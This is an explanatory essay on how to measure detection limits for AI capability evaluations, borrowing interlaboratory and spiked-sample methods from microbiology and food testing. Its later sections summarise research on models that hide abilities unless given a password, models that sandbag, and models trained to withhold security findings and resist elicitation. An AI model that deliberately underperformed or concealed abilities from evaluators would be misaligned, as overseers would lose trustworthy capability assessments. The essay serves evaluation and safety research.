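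Across laboratories, ln aᵢ is normally distributed, and ηᵢⱼ is the sum of the factors' effects. The total variance is the variance between laboratories plus the variance from each factor.

Their five-laboratory study, which gave the earlier estimate of a, also varies five factors: technician, culture medium, thawing process, incubator and background flora (the other microbes in the sample). Each factor has two levels, so there are 32 combinations. Each laboratory tests only eight, chosen so that every pair of levels from two different factors occurs equally often. For each combination, the laboratory runs one test on a blank, four at 0.8 colony-forming units per millilitre and one at 10.

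This comes to 240 tests. ISO's conventional design, in which each laboratory keeps its conditions constant, requires at least eight laboratories and 256 tests. The factorial design therefore mainly reduces the number of laboratories needed, and it also shows which conditions matter.

At 0.8 units per millilitre, the laboratories' detection rates ranged from 25% to 69%. Within the first laboratory, one combination of conditions gave no positives in four tests, while two others each gave four out of four. Some of this variation is chance, which the model separates from real differences in sensitivity. Uhlig and Gowik estimate the total standard deviation of log sensitivity, σ, at 0.76.

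Since LOD95 is about 3/a, its logarithm varies as much as that of a. The upper and lower 95% limits lie 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average, so their ratio is

exp(2 × 1.96 × 0.76) = exp(3.92 × 0.76) ≈ 20.

The average LOD95 is about 4.9 organisms per millilitre, but the range across laboratories and conditions is about 1.1 to 22. The lower end can't be taken literally, because even a perfect method has an LOD95 of 3. The upper end matters more for safety, because a laboratory that quotes 4.9 could be missing samples with several times as many organisms.

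The 20-fold figure is uncertain. Uhlig and Gowik consider an estimate of σ reliable if its relative standard error is below 30%, and five laboratories were enough to achieve this in their simulations. But if σ were 30% lower or higher, the ratio would be about 8 or 48.

They suspected that uneven samples explained part of the spread, so they also compared the method with a reference method in the same laboratories. They report a standard deviation of 0.49 for the ratio of the two methods' detection limits and call it considerably smaller than 0.76. However, the 0.49 was calculated with base-10 logarithms and the 0.76 with natural ones. In natural logarithms, 0.49 becomes about 1.1, which is larger than 0.76, so the comparison doesn't show that uneven samples explained any of the spread.

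Other methods vary much less. In ISO's gluten example, an average laboratory reaches 80% detection at about 1.7 mg/kg, a top-performing one at 1.3 and a low-performing one at 2.2. *A protocol for the validation of qualitative methods of detection* (Macarthur and von Holst, 2012) proposes reporting this variation as a range of detection limits instead of a single value. The range is calculated from an interval that should contain the detection probabilities of 95% of laboratories.

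### Teams in place of laboratories

For an AI evaluation, let aᵢ be the elicitation efficiency of team i, p the model's true per-attempt success rate and k the number of attempts. For small success rates, the model becomes

ln(−ln(1 − PODᵢⱼ)) = ln aᵢ + ln p + ln k + ηᵢⱼ,

where ηᵢⱼ now contains the effects of the prompt family, scaffold, tool set and context handling (what the software does when a run outgrows the model's working memory).

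When one team makes 300 attempts with one scaffold, aᵢ and ηᵢⱼ are the same in every attempt. If the scaffold cuts off the end of long tool outputs, for example, it does so all 300 times. From these attempts, the team can accurately estimate how often the model succeeds with its own setup, but not whether another team would do better. The attempts correspond to what ISO calls repeatability conditions, in which the same technician runs tests one after another on the same equipment. Under ISO's reproducibility conditions, different laboratories run the tests.

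To replicate the whole procedure, a new team must receive the model, the written instructions and the budget, and start from the beginning. Each complete run by one team on one model is called an elicitation campaign, and it ends in "detected" or "not detected".

Suppose the average team brings out half of a model's true success rate, so its detection limit with 300 attempts is about 2%. No one has measured σ for AI teams, but if it were 0.76, as in the microbiology example, a campaign with a randomly chosen team and settings would detect a 2% success rate only about 89% of the time. The rate would have to be about 3.2% for such a campaign to detect it 95% of the time, and about 9% for 97.5% of teams and settings to each have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. An evaluator who quotes a detection limit should therefore say whether it applies to the average team, to a randomly chosen team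 and settings, or to nearly all teams and settings.

With four factors at two levels each, an evaluator could use these eight of the 16 combinations:

| Setting | Prompt family | Scaffold | Tools | Context handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Minimal | Command line | Drop oldest text |
| 2 | Plain | Minimal | Command line and browser | Summarise |
| 3 | Plain | Full-featured | Command line | Summarise |
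| 4 | Plain | Full-featured | Command line and browser | Drop oldest text |
| 5 | Plan first | Minimal | Command line | Summarise |
| 6 | Plan first | Minimal | Command line and browser | Drop oldest text |
| 7 | Plan first | Full-featured | Command line | Drop oldest text |
| 8 | Plan first | Full-featured | Command line and browser | Summarise |

Each team would write its own prompts within the stated family and fix problems as they arose. It would also test every setting on models of known strength, including one that lacks the capability.

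The choice of combinations matters because a prompt may help only with a particular scaffold. In Uhlig and Gowik's design, the thawing process is at level 1 whenever the technician and the culture medium have the same level number. If one technician worked well only with one medium, this could look like an effect of thawing. With the eight combinations above, the effect of a single factor can't be confused with that of a pair of others, though the effects of two pairs can still be confused with each other. Testing all 16 combinations would remove that problem but double the number of tests.

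Five teams that each ran six evaluations in each of eight settings would run 240 evaluations in total. At 300 attempts per evaluation and $10 per attempt, a single task would cost $720,000 before staff. A single organisation could start with a cheaper version. Uhlig and Gowik note that a laboratory validating a method in-house can use days or weeks in place of laboratories. An evaluator could likewise run separate campaigns with different staff, but would miss the effect of any habits all the staff share.

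### What existing protocols standardise

UK AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for running experiments. Researchers following it establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent data leakage. They must report both negative and positive results in a consistent format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. The checklist also covers designing prompts, building scaffolds, using tools and fixing egregious failures. UK AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which a working group coordinates.

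The checklist should reduce variation caused by carelessness. But two teams could follow it and still build different scaffolds, so it doesn't remove or measure the differences between teams.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from government institutes, builds on this protocol. It recommends dividing the test items into separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should record every change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also record which provider runs the model, since providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The guidance does not cover agentic evaluations, although it notes that many of the practices apply to them.

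The separate final set guards against mistaking a lucky score for better elicitation. Suppose a team tries each of 20 prompts on 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 10% with every prompt. If the results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one prompt will score 20% or more.

### How much scaffolds and teams change results

The published comparisons below give some idea of the spread. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) is the source for Claude Opus 4.5, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) is the source for customer service. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) and those for hacking from Petrov and Volkov, both citing earlier work. The last column compares −ln(1 − score), which is proportional to sensitivity in the laboratory model if each score is treated as the probability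 of success on a single task.

| Model and tasks | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Ratio of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | Scaffold | 45.9% | 55.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, customer service | Scaffold | 40% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software | Low or high elicitation | 33% | 62.2% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, hacking | Five weeks of elicitation | 40% | 92% | 4.9 |

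These ratios are rough because the scores are averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. The customer-service scores come from one run of 15 tasks, so chance alone could produce differences about half as large as those observed. People are also more likely to publish large gaps than small ones. Still, the ratios are roughly in line with the microbiology example. With σ at 0.76, two randomly chosen combinations of laboratory and conditions would differ more than twofold in sensitivity about half the time.

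Recent scaffolds sometimes produce similar scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of a set of software problems with a minimal scaffold and 77.6% with a full-featured one. The developer's own score was 80.9%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Even so, one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 percentage points lower with one scaffold than with the other two, so the choice of scaffold can matter for a particular model even when its average effect is small.

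Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score much. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks, using a statistical model similar to Uhlig and Gowik's, and found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models. An evaluator who relies on a benchmark average could therefore miss a change on the task they care about.

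Hardy and colleagues also measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for one on reproducing scientific results. These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking by at most 0.10, because some models do better or worse with particular scaffolds, and those effects average out only over more scaffolds.

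Rankings also omit some information that matters for detection. A scaffold that halved every model's success rate would double the detection limit without changing the ranking.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a laboratory trial. Government institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested the same two models on two sets of hacking tasks. They began with a common set-up of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools, then varied the prompts, tools, token limit and temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output).

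Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on the success rate. On the easier tasks, one model scored about 62% or 63% with two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning, down from 67.5%. Without the tool for running Python, the models found other ways to run it, but used 13 and 120 times as many tokens. Higher temperatures reduced the success rate of one model but not the other, a difference that an evaluator can miss by testing only one model.

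UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, acknowledges the exercise's limited statistical power and small number of variations. The final statistical model also has no term for the institute, which matters more for a detection limit. The exercise therefore measures the effects of particular settings, but not how much results would differ if each institute developed its own elicitation from scratch.

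A trial with independent teams would also need independent software. In the joint exercise, the models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If every team used the same faulty environment, their results could agree closely and all be too low.

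## Estimating the detection limit on models with known capabilities

Even when teams agree, they may all have missed the same capabilities. To measure how much they miss, evaluators need to test models whose capabilities they already know, much as laboratories test their methods on spiked samples.

Yilmaz and Mahroum (2026), in *Analytical Performance and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Multiplex RT-qPCR Platform*, estimated detection limits for a test for 14 causes of meningitis and encephalitis. They added known amounts of each pathogen to spinal fluid that had tested negative. In a quick first series, they ran four tests at each concentration to find the lowest one at which all four were positive. They then ran 24 tests at that concentration and 24 each at double, half, a third and a quarter of it. They fitted a curve for the probability of a positive result and took the concentration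 at which it reached 95% as the detection limit. The limits ranged from 472 to 2,118 genome copies per millilitre, depending on the pathogen.

Engineers use a similar approach to assess methods of finding cracks in bridges. According to *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026), they inspect samples with damage of known size in a realistic environment, then fit a curve to the hits and misses.

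An AI evaluator could follow these steps:

1. Fix the elicitation budget in writing, including the attempts, tokens, tools, fine-tuning and staff hours, and the rule for counting a capability as detected.
2. Collect models whose true per-attempt success rates range from very low to high, along with some blanks.
3. Give the models to the testing teams under code names and in random order, without saying how many are blanks.
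4. Have the teams run a complete elicitation campaign on each model and record "detected" or "not detected".
5. Fit a curve with the true success rate on the horizontal axis, and read off LOD95. Report the share of blanks "detected" beside it.
6. Check the limit on fresh models. AOAC International does not allow laboratories to use one reference material both to calibrate a procedure and to validate its results. Similarly, models that a team practised on can't confirm its detection limit.

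The strengths in step 2 need to cover the part of the curve that rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure makes 200 attempts and brings out 40% of a model's true success rate. It would then detect the capability in these shares of campaigns:

| True success rate per attempt | Campaigns that detect the capability |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 80% |
| 4% | 96% |
| 8% | over 99% |

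The three weakest models give the most information about the curve's shape. If the evaluator used only the two strongest, nearly every campaign would be positive, as happened at the higher concentrations in the gluten study.

An evaluator can use more strengths without running more tests. FDA's *Proposed Use of a 50 % Limit of Detection Value* (2005) compares two hypothetical designs with 190 tests each, one spread over seven concentrations and the other over three. Their 95% confidence intervals for LOD50 are almost the same, at 0.575 to 0.875 and 0.55 to 0.875 organisms per portion respectively. An evaluator can therefore run a few campaigns on each of many models, which also makes the result less dependent on any one model.

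FDA recommends LOD50 because the middle of the curve can be located more precisely than its ends. An evaluator could also estimate LOD50 and convert it to LOD95, which on the simple curve is ln 20 / ln 2, or about 4.3, times LOD50. But this multiple depends on the shape of the curve. If the natural logarithm of elicitation efficiency varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5, the multiple is about 5.6. FDA's example converts an LOD50 of 1.26 organisms into an LOD90 of 2.87, whereas the simple curve with imperfect detection would give 4.2. An evaluator who wants LOD95 should therefore test some models near that level.

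### Models with a hidden ability

The best-known candidates for reference samples are model organisms, which researchers train to have a known hidden capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced one kind, the password-locked model, which performs well when its prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues built them because they knew of only a few natural cases of ordinary prompting failing to bring out an ability that a model had.

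The password gives the evaluator the true success rate, which is unknown for an ordinary model. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts with the password, and a team without the password gets it to succeed in 4%. The team's elicitation efficiency, a, is then 0.4. One locked model can provide several true success rates if the evaluator uses tasks of different difficulty, but those tasks share a lock, so a team that breaks it for one may break it for all of them.

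Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. On explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on good demonstrations never matched performance with the password. Demonstrations that were often wrong also left part of the ability hidden, no matter how many were used. A value of *a* therefore applies to a particular task and quality of demonstration.

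*The Elicitation Game* added a second kind of model organism, made by a method called circuit-breaking, which trains both the model's internal activity and its answers to change when the password is missing. Prompting recovered hidden multiple-choice ability from both kinds of model organism, but only fine-tuning brought out the coding ability hidden in a circuit-broken model. A campaign limited to prompting could therefore have a useful detection limit for multiple-choice ability and none for coding ability.

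Fine-tuning on more demonstrations can make detection more reliable without raising average performance much. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models prompted to underperform. They used 4, 8 or 16 correct demonstrations and ran five trials with each number. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning for one model, Qwen3-32B, on school science questions, where it scored about 18% before training.

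| Demonstrations | Average score | Standard deviation between trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 32 points |
| 8 | 79% | 25 points |
| 16 | 92% | 1 point |

The figures for four demonstrations are consistent with four trials reaching about 91% and one staying at about 19%. With a cutoff of 80%, for example, four demonstrations would have detected the ability in four of the five trials, and sixteen demonstrations would have detected it in all five. With so few trials, even detection in all five shows only that the probability of detection is at least 55%, with 95% confidence. For detection in four of five, that lower bound falls to 34%.

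The spread was smaller for the other model, Mistral-24B, whose standard deviation on the same questions fell from 10 points with four demonstrations to 2 with eight. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested a method that trains far fewer parameters, and with four demonstrations its standard deviation was about 3 points for both models. The number of demonstrations therefore defines a budget only if the evaluator also specifies the training method and the model.

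It would be convenient if some model organisms were simply harder than others, since evaluators could then test their procedures on the hardest. The results that Niyigaba and colleagues report for the two kinds of locked model don't follow that pattern. The table shows the accuracy recovered from two versions of a Mistral model by putting five solved examples in the prompt or by full fine-tuning:

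| Model and method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Base version, examples in the prompt | 58% | 27% |
| Base version, fine-tuning | 28% | 58% |
| Instruction-tuned version, examples in the prompt | 51% | 28% |
| Instruction-tuned version, fine-tuning | 18% | 29% |

Capabilities were harder to elicit by prompting in circuit-broken models and by fine-tuning in password-locked models. An evaluator who tested only one kind of model could choose the wrong elicitation procedure and report a detection limit that doesn't hold for the other kind.

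A laboratory can often obtain food that contains no *Listeria* to use as a blank, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by using a much smaller model, or one whose training data left out the subject. For procedures that include fine-tuning, a control task serves as the blank.

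### A worked detection limit

Suppose a procedure makes 200 independent attempts, and one success counts as detection. For k attempts and elicitation efficiency a, the formula for repeated attempts gives

LOD95 = (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) / a.

With k = 200, the top of the fraction is about 1.5%. That is the limit if elicitation is perfect. Now suppose that tests on model organisms show that the typical team brings out 40% of the true success rate, and that ln a is normally distributed between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5. These are invented figures, and they give the following limits:

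| What the limit covers | LOD95, as a true success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Perfect elicitation | 1.5% |
| The typical team | 3.7% |
| A randomly chosen team | 4.7% |
| At least 97.5% of teams | 9.9% |

The last figure, a cautious limit of about 10%, is the typical team's limit multiplied by exp(1.96 × 0.5), or about 2.7. It is almost seven times the limit for perfect elicitation with the same number of attempts.

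A model that always succeeds under ideal elicitation has a true rate of 100%, so it succeeds at a rate of a under the procedure. When a is below about 1.5%, even this model has a more than 5% chance of failing all 200 attempts. The formula then gives an LOD95 above 100%, which no model can reach, and the evaluator should report that the procedure has no 95% detection limit at this budget.

This can happen for the cautious limit alone. If the typical team's a is 2%, its LOD95 is 74%, but the cautious formula gives 198%. So the typical team has a limit, though a poor one, and no limit covers 97.5% of teams.

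If *a* is low but above zero, more attempts lower the detection limit. If *a* is 1%, for example, 1,000 attempts give a limit of about 30%. If *a* is zero because the procedure lacks a necessary tool, no number of attempts will produce a limit.

### How many campaigns are enough

To show with 95% confidence that a procedure detects a given model at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 detections in 59 independent campaigns. A procedure that detected the model less often would pass this test less than 5% of the time, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. (AOAC International's figure of 60 comes from a table of selected sample sizes that uses an approximate interval.)

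Laboratories often accept weaker evidence. Many confirm a 95% detection limit with 19 positives in 20 tests, and Yilmaz and Mahroum required 23 in 24. The table shows what these results support on their own and how often a procedure with a true detection probability of 99% would achieve them.

| Required detections | Detection probability supported with 95% confidence | Chance that a 99% procedure passes |
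|---|---|---|
| At least 19 of 20 | 78% | 98% |
| At least 23 of 24 | 82% | 98% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 82% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 55% |
| At least 92 of 93 | 95% | 76% |

Results such as 19 of 20 are more persuasive when a fitted curve also puts the limit near that concentration, because the tests at other concentrations add evidence. An evaluator who tests one model 20 times doesn't have this additional evidence.

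The strict test also has a drawback, because a procedure that detects a model exactly 95% of the time has only about a 5% chance of scoring 59 out of 59. To have a good chance of passing, the evaluator should use a model well above the expected limit. On the simple curve, the procedure detects a model at 2.3 times the LOD95 99.9% of the time, so it passes the test 94% of the time. The evaluator has then confirmed a limit at that higher strength.

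Blanks need a similar number of campaigns. If a procedure gives no positives in 20 campaigns on blanks, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is at most 5% takes 59 campaigns without a positive, and showing that it is at most 1% takes 299.

These calculations count campaigns, but 59 campaigns by one team on one model show only how reliably that team detects that model's capability. For an ordinary laboratory trial of a yes-or-no method, AOAC International recommends recruiting 12 to 15 laboratories and requires valid results from at least ten. Each laboratory runs six tests at each of five concentrations, so the smallest acceptable trial has 300 tests. Nobody appears to have run an AI trial on that scale.

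### What the campaigns would cost

The closest existing trial is a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, two that hid abilities and three harmless decoys. Two of the decoys had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests. The second team did not know how the first had trained the models and was not allowed to compare them with one another.

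After 160 person-hours in which they weren't allowed to train the models, the testers had classified one of the five correctly and wrongly suspected all three decoys. After a further 80 hours in which they could, they had classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full hidden performance, but the testers ran out of time to try it on every model and test. It also sometimes improved the decoys, so an improvement alone didn't prove that a model had hidden capabilities.

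The exercise covered ten models, including those in a practice round, and one testing team. Taylor and colleagues say that this is too few to estimate detection rates. The testers were also looking for deliberate concealment, which is different from testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. But the exercise shows that blind testing with decoys is practical, and how much work it takes.

The testers spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, 59 campaigns would take about 2,800 hours. A full curve with 24 campaigns at each of five strengths, plus 20 on blanks, would take about 6,700 hours, or almost four years of one person's work. If each of these 140 campaigns included 200 runs at UK AISI's average of $10 per run, the runs would cost $280,000 for a single task.

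Stopping each campaign at the first success would not change the yes-or-no result, and with a = 0.4 and the five strengths in the first table, it would cut the cost of the runs to about $160,000. Blanks would still need all 200 attempts.

Evaluators can save more staff time by recording the success rate in each campaign instead of only "detected" or "not detected", just as bridge inspectors sometimes record the size of the signal that a crack produces. Suppose ten teams each test a strong model organism and calculate *a* by dividing their success rate by the rate with the password. The evaluator can use these ten values to estimate the average and spread of ln *a*, then calculate the cautious limit. In the worked example, a trial of this size would take 480 staff hours and put the 10% limit somewhere between about 6% and 17%.

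This shortcut assumes that the procedure is as efficient at bringing out weak capabilities as strong ones, and that the least efficient teams follow the same normal distribution as the rest. Running fifty-nine direct campaigns near the limit avoids both assumptions. A sensible compromise is to estimate *a* on strong models, then run fewer blind campaigns on weaker ones to test the prediction.

Measuring the weak models' true strengths also costs money. To estimate a 1% success rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 25 successes, which takes about 2,500 attempts with the password. If each attempt costs $10, one point on the horizontal axis costs $25,000.

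In a food-testing example from AOAC International, a reference sample of peanut butter cost $649 in 2009, more than 60% of what a laboratory might charge for the analysis. An AI evaluator can copy a model organism almost for free. But a team that has already tested one can't test it blind again, and researchers have published many of the existing ones. Evaluators will need a supply of unpublished model organisms, and most of the expense will be in making and checking them.

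### Whether planted capabilities resemble natural ones

The main objection to this approach is that a planted capability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. AOAC International raises a similar concern about laboratory tests of food, warning that an added substance may not be bound to the food as a naturally occurring one is, and so may be easier to extract. It therefore prefers reference materials that contain the substance naturally, and treats adding the substance, known as spiking, as a weaker substitute.

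There is evidence that some planted capabilities are too easy to elicit. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for their own reasons. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that further training readily brought out what their password-locked models were hiding. They argue that recovering an ability with a few prompts is better evidence that the model hides it poorly than that the method is strong. They also require a model to retain the ability it hides, because an evaluator learns nothing from failing to elicit an ability that training has destroyed.

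Finke and colleagues trained models that find security flaws in computer code but don't report the ones that a weaker reviewer would miss. They checked that the models could still find these flaws by looking for the right answer in their private reasoning. Their strongest model resisted prompting much better than earlier ones and partly resisted training. It may be too hard a test for an ordinary evaluation, because they trained it to resist elicitation, and most models that fail a test have had no such training.

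A planted behaviour can be much easier to find in one model than in another, even when it is equally strong in both. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with tools that examine a model's internal activity. Success varied widely with the training method, and the methods that made one quirk hard to find didn't reliably do the same for another.

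Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the original models' answers, passing on the quirk. One tool identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original models and 16% of the time in the new ones. Changing only the order of the training data, which they tested for one quirk, made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation between methods.

A procedure could also look worse than it is if training has damaged the models it is tested on. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two models that each showed a planted behaviour 71% of the time. One chatted normally, while the other had begun to repeat itself. Across 19 models from the collection that Szablewski and colleagues built, one of the tools recovered planted behaviours better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

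This evidence concerns tools that read a model's internal activity, and the models in the larger study had only about a billion parameters. It doesn't show that elicitation would vary as much. But the Mistral results show that the way a capability is hidden can reverse the ranking of two elicitation methods, so the objection applies to elicitation too.

Locked models also represent only one reason for failure. A password-locked model has the full ability but shows it only when the prompt contains the password. An ordinary model may fail because it lacks a tool, runs out of tokens, or has a scaffold that doesn't keep track of a long task. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning a locked model can't show how much tools or scaffolds would add. Reference models for agent evaluations would have to include abilities that appear only with the right software. One model in the contest that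 Taylor and colleagues describe comes closer, because it underperformed only on hacking tasks when it had tools.

An evaluator can measure part of the problem by planting the same capability in several ways and treating the planting method as another source of variation. If the method added as much variation as the differences between teams did in the worked example, the total standard deviation of ln a would be about 0.71, and the cautious limit would rise from about 10% to about 15%. The calculation still assumes that natural capabilities are no harder to find than the range of planted ones suggests, and evaluators can't prove that by testing more planted models.

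The objection is strong enough that evaluators shouldn't present a detection limit measured on model organisms as a limit for capabilities in general. They should name the kinds of model they used and report the highest limit among them. A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a procedure regularly misses an ability that a single demonstration can unlock, it isn't ready for use on a model that might be dangerous.

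### Natural reference models

Evaluators could avoid planting a capability by using older models. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have often brought out abilities that nobody had noticed, sometimes long after a model's release. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of some models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator could test whether today's procedure finds an ability in an old model that the original evaluators missed.

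Today's evaluators have learned from those discoveries. If the procedure includes a prompting trick invented for this model, the test will be too easy. It would be fairer to use a procedure written before the discovery, but then we would be estimating the old procedure's detection limit instead of the current one's. Blinding is also harder, since experienced testers may recognise a well-known model from its answers.

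The true strength of an old model's ability is also uncertain. Later users have established only a lower bound, and better elicitation might raise it. If the true success rate is higher than the best one on record, the evaluator will overestimate *a* and report a detection limit that is too low. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the abilities that someone eventually found.

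Evaluators can create more natural cases by testing a current model with a large compute budget. In UK AISI's hacking tests, models solved some tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator could use the results at the larger budget as the reference, then measure how often a procedure with a smaller budget detects the same abilities. The capabilities are real, and the tests can use the tools and tasks of an ordinary evaluation. However, the reference is only as good as the larger-budget procedure, and an ability that both procedures miss will appear to be absent.

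Food laboratories often make their own reference material because certified material is expensive, and check its value by analysing it alongside a certified sample. An AI evaluator could similarly use planted models for most campaigns and a few natural cases as a check. If the procedure elicits about the same share of ability in both, the planted models are probably reasonable substitutes for natural cases on that kind of task. If it does much worse on the natural cases, the evaluator should raise the detection limit accordingly or stop using those planted models.

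### Comparing two procedures instead

When no one knows the true strength of a capability, an evaluator can still compare the detection limits of two procedures, just as laboratories compare a new method with a reference method.

Raut, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *ThermiQuant™ AquaStream*, tested the same viral DNA in tubes and on small pads of paper. The LOD95 was 110 copies per reaction in tubes and 39 on paper. The difference was proportionally larger when measured by concentration, at 22 copies per microlitre against 5, because the paper test used a larger sample. Comparisons of elicitation procedures also depend on the unit, since one procedure may need fewer attempts than another but cost more per attempt. The evaluator has to say whether the comparison is for equal numbers of attempts or equal spending.

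A relative limit removes part of the objection to planted capabilities. If planting makes an ability three times as easy to find for both procedures, that factor cancels in the ratio. But planting may not affect both equally. With the base version of the Mistral model, examples in the prompt recovered about twice as much accuracy as fine-tuning when the model was password-locked, but less than half as much when it was circuit-broken. Evaluators should therefore compare procedures on several kinds of model, including natural cases, and distrust a ratio that changes a lot between them.

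Relative limits are most useful for deciding whether a cheaper procedure can replace an expensive one, or whether a scaffold update has made elicitation worse. They can't show that either procedure is good enough. Two procedures that each elicit 1% of a model's true success rate have a relative limit of 1, but with 200 attempts neither has a 95% detection limit.

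## Reporting a negative result and judging what it rules out

After n independent attempts without a success, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate under that procedure is below about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of 520 prompts that produce no harmful answer, for which the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

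Unlike a validated detection limit, the 3/n bound requires no evidence that the procedure works, though the two are easy to confuse because the same formula gave the detection limit for a fixed number of attempts. An evaluator whose scaffold crashes on every run will also record 520 failures and calculate a bound of 0.57%. That bound will be correct, since the model's success rate with that scaffold is below 0.57%. Validating a detection limit requires running the procedure on models with known capabilities, which would have exposed the broken scaffold. In the invented example with 200 attempts, the bound on the success rate under the procedure is 1.5%, while the cautious limit on the true success rate is about 10%.

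The bound also depends on how independent the attempts are. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, a benchmark is only about 29% as informative as its size suggests. For 520 prompts, this would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

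In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were harmful. As Kaur points out, readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

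### Testing against a danger threshold

A bound is more useful if someone has decided what success rate would be dangerous. In their 2026 conference paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative claim as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator assumes that the success rate is at or above the danger threshold, and rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely for it to be plausible. To reject it at a threshold of 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator must see no successes in 299 attempts, or at most one in 473.

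Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, or too small to support the policy claims made from them. For example, 50 failures in a row only put the success rate below 5.8%, so they can't support a claim that it is below 1%.

Small tests can also fail models that are below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts. An evaluator who wants to clear such models more often needs a larger test that allows some successes.

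Sequential testing can reduce the number of attempts needed. After each attempt, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be if the true success rate were at the threshold with how probable they would be at some lower rate. Testing stops when the evidence for one rate over the other is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

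For example, with a threshold of 1% and a lower rate of 0.1%, a fixed test that allows one success in 473 attempts wrongly clears a model at the threshold 5% of the time and correctly clears a model at the lower rate 92% of the time. A sequential test designed for the same error rates can clear a model after 322 failures in a row, 32% fewer attempts. Each success adds about 255 to the number of failures required. No valid test can clear a model after fewer than 299 failures in a row, because a shorter run would clear a model at the threshold more than 5% of the time.

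Evaluators often test for several dangerous capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one test wrongly clears it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore include corrections for multiple tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, it raises the number of failures required for each capability from 299 to 528.

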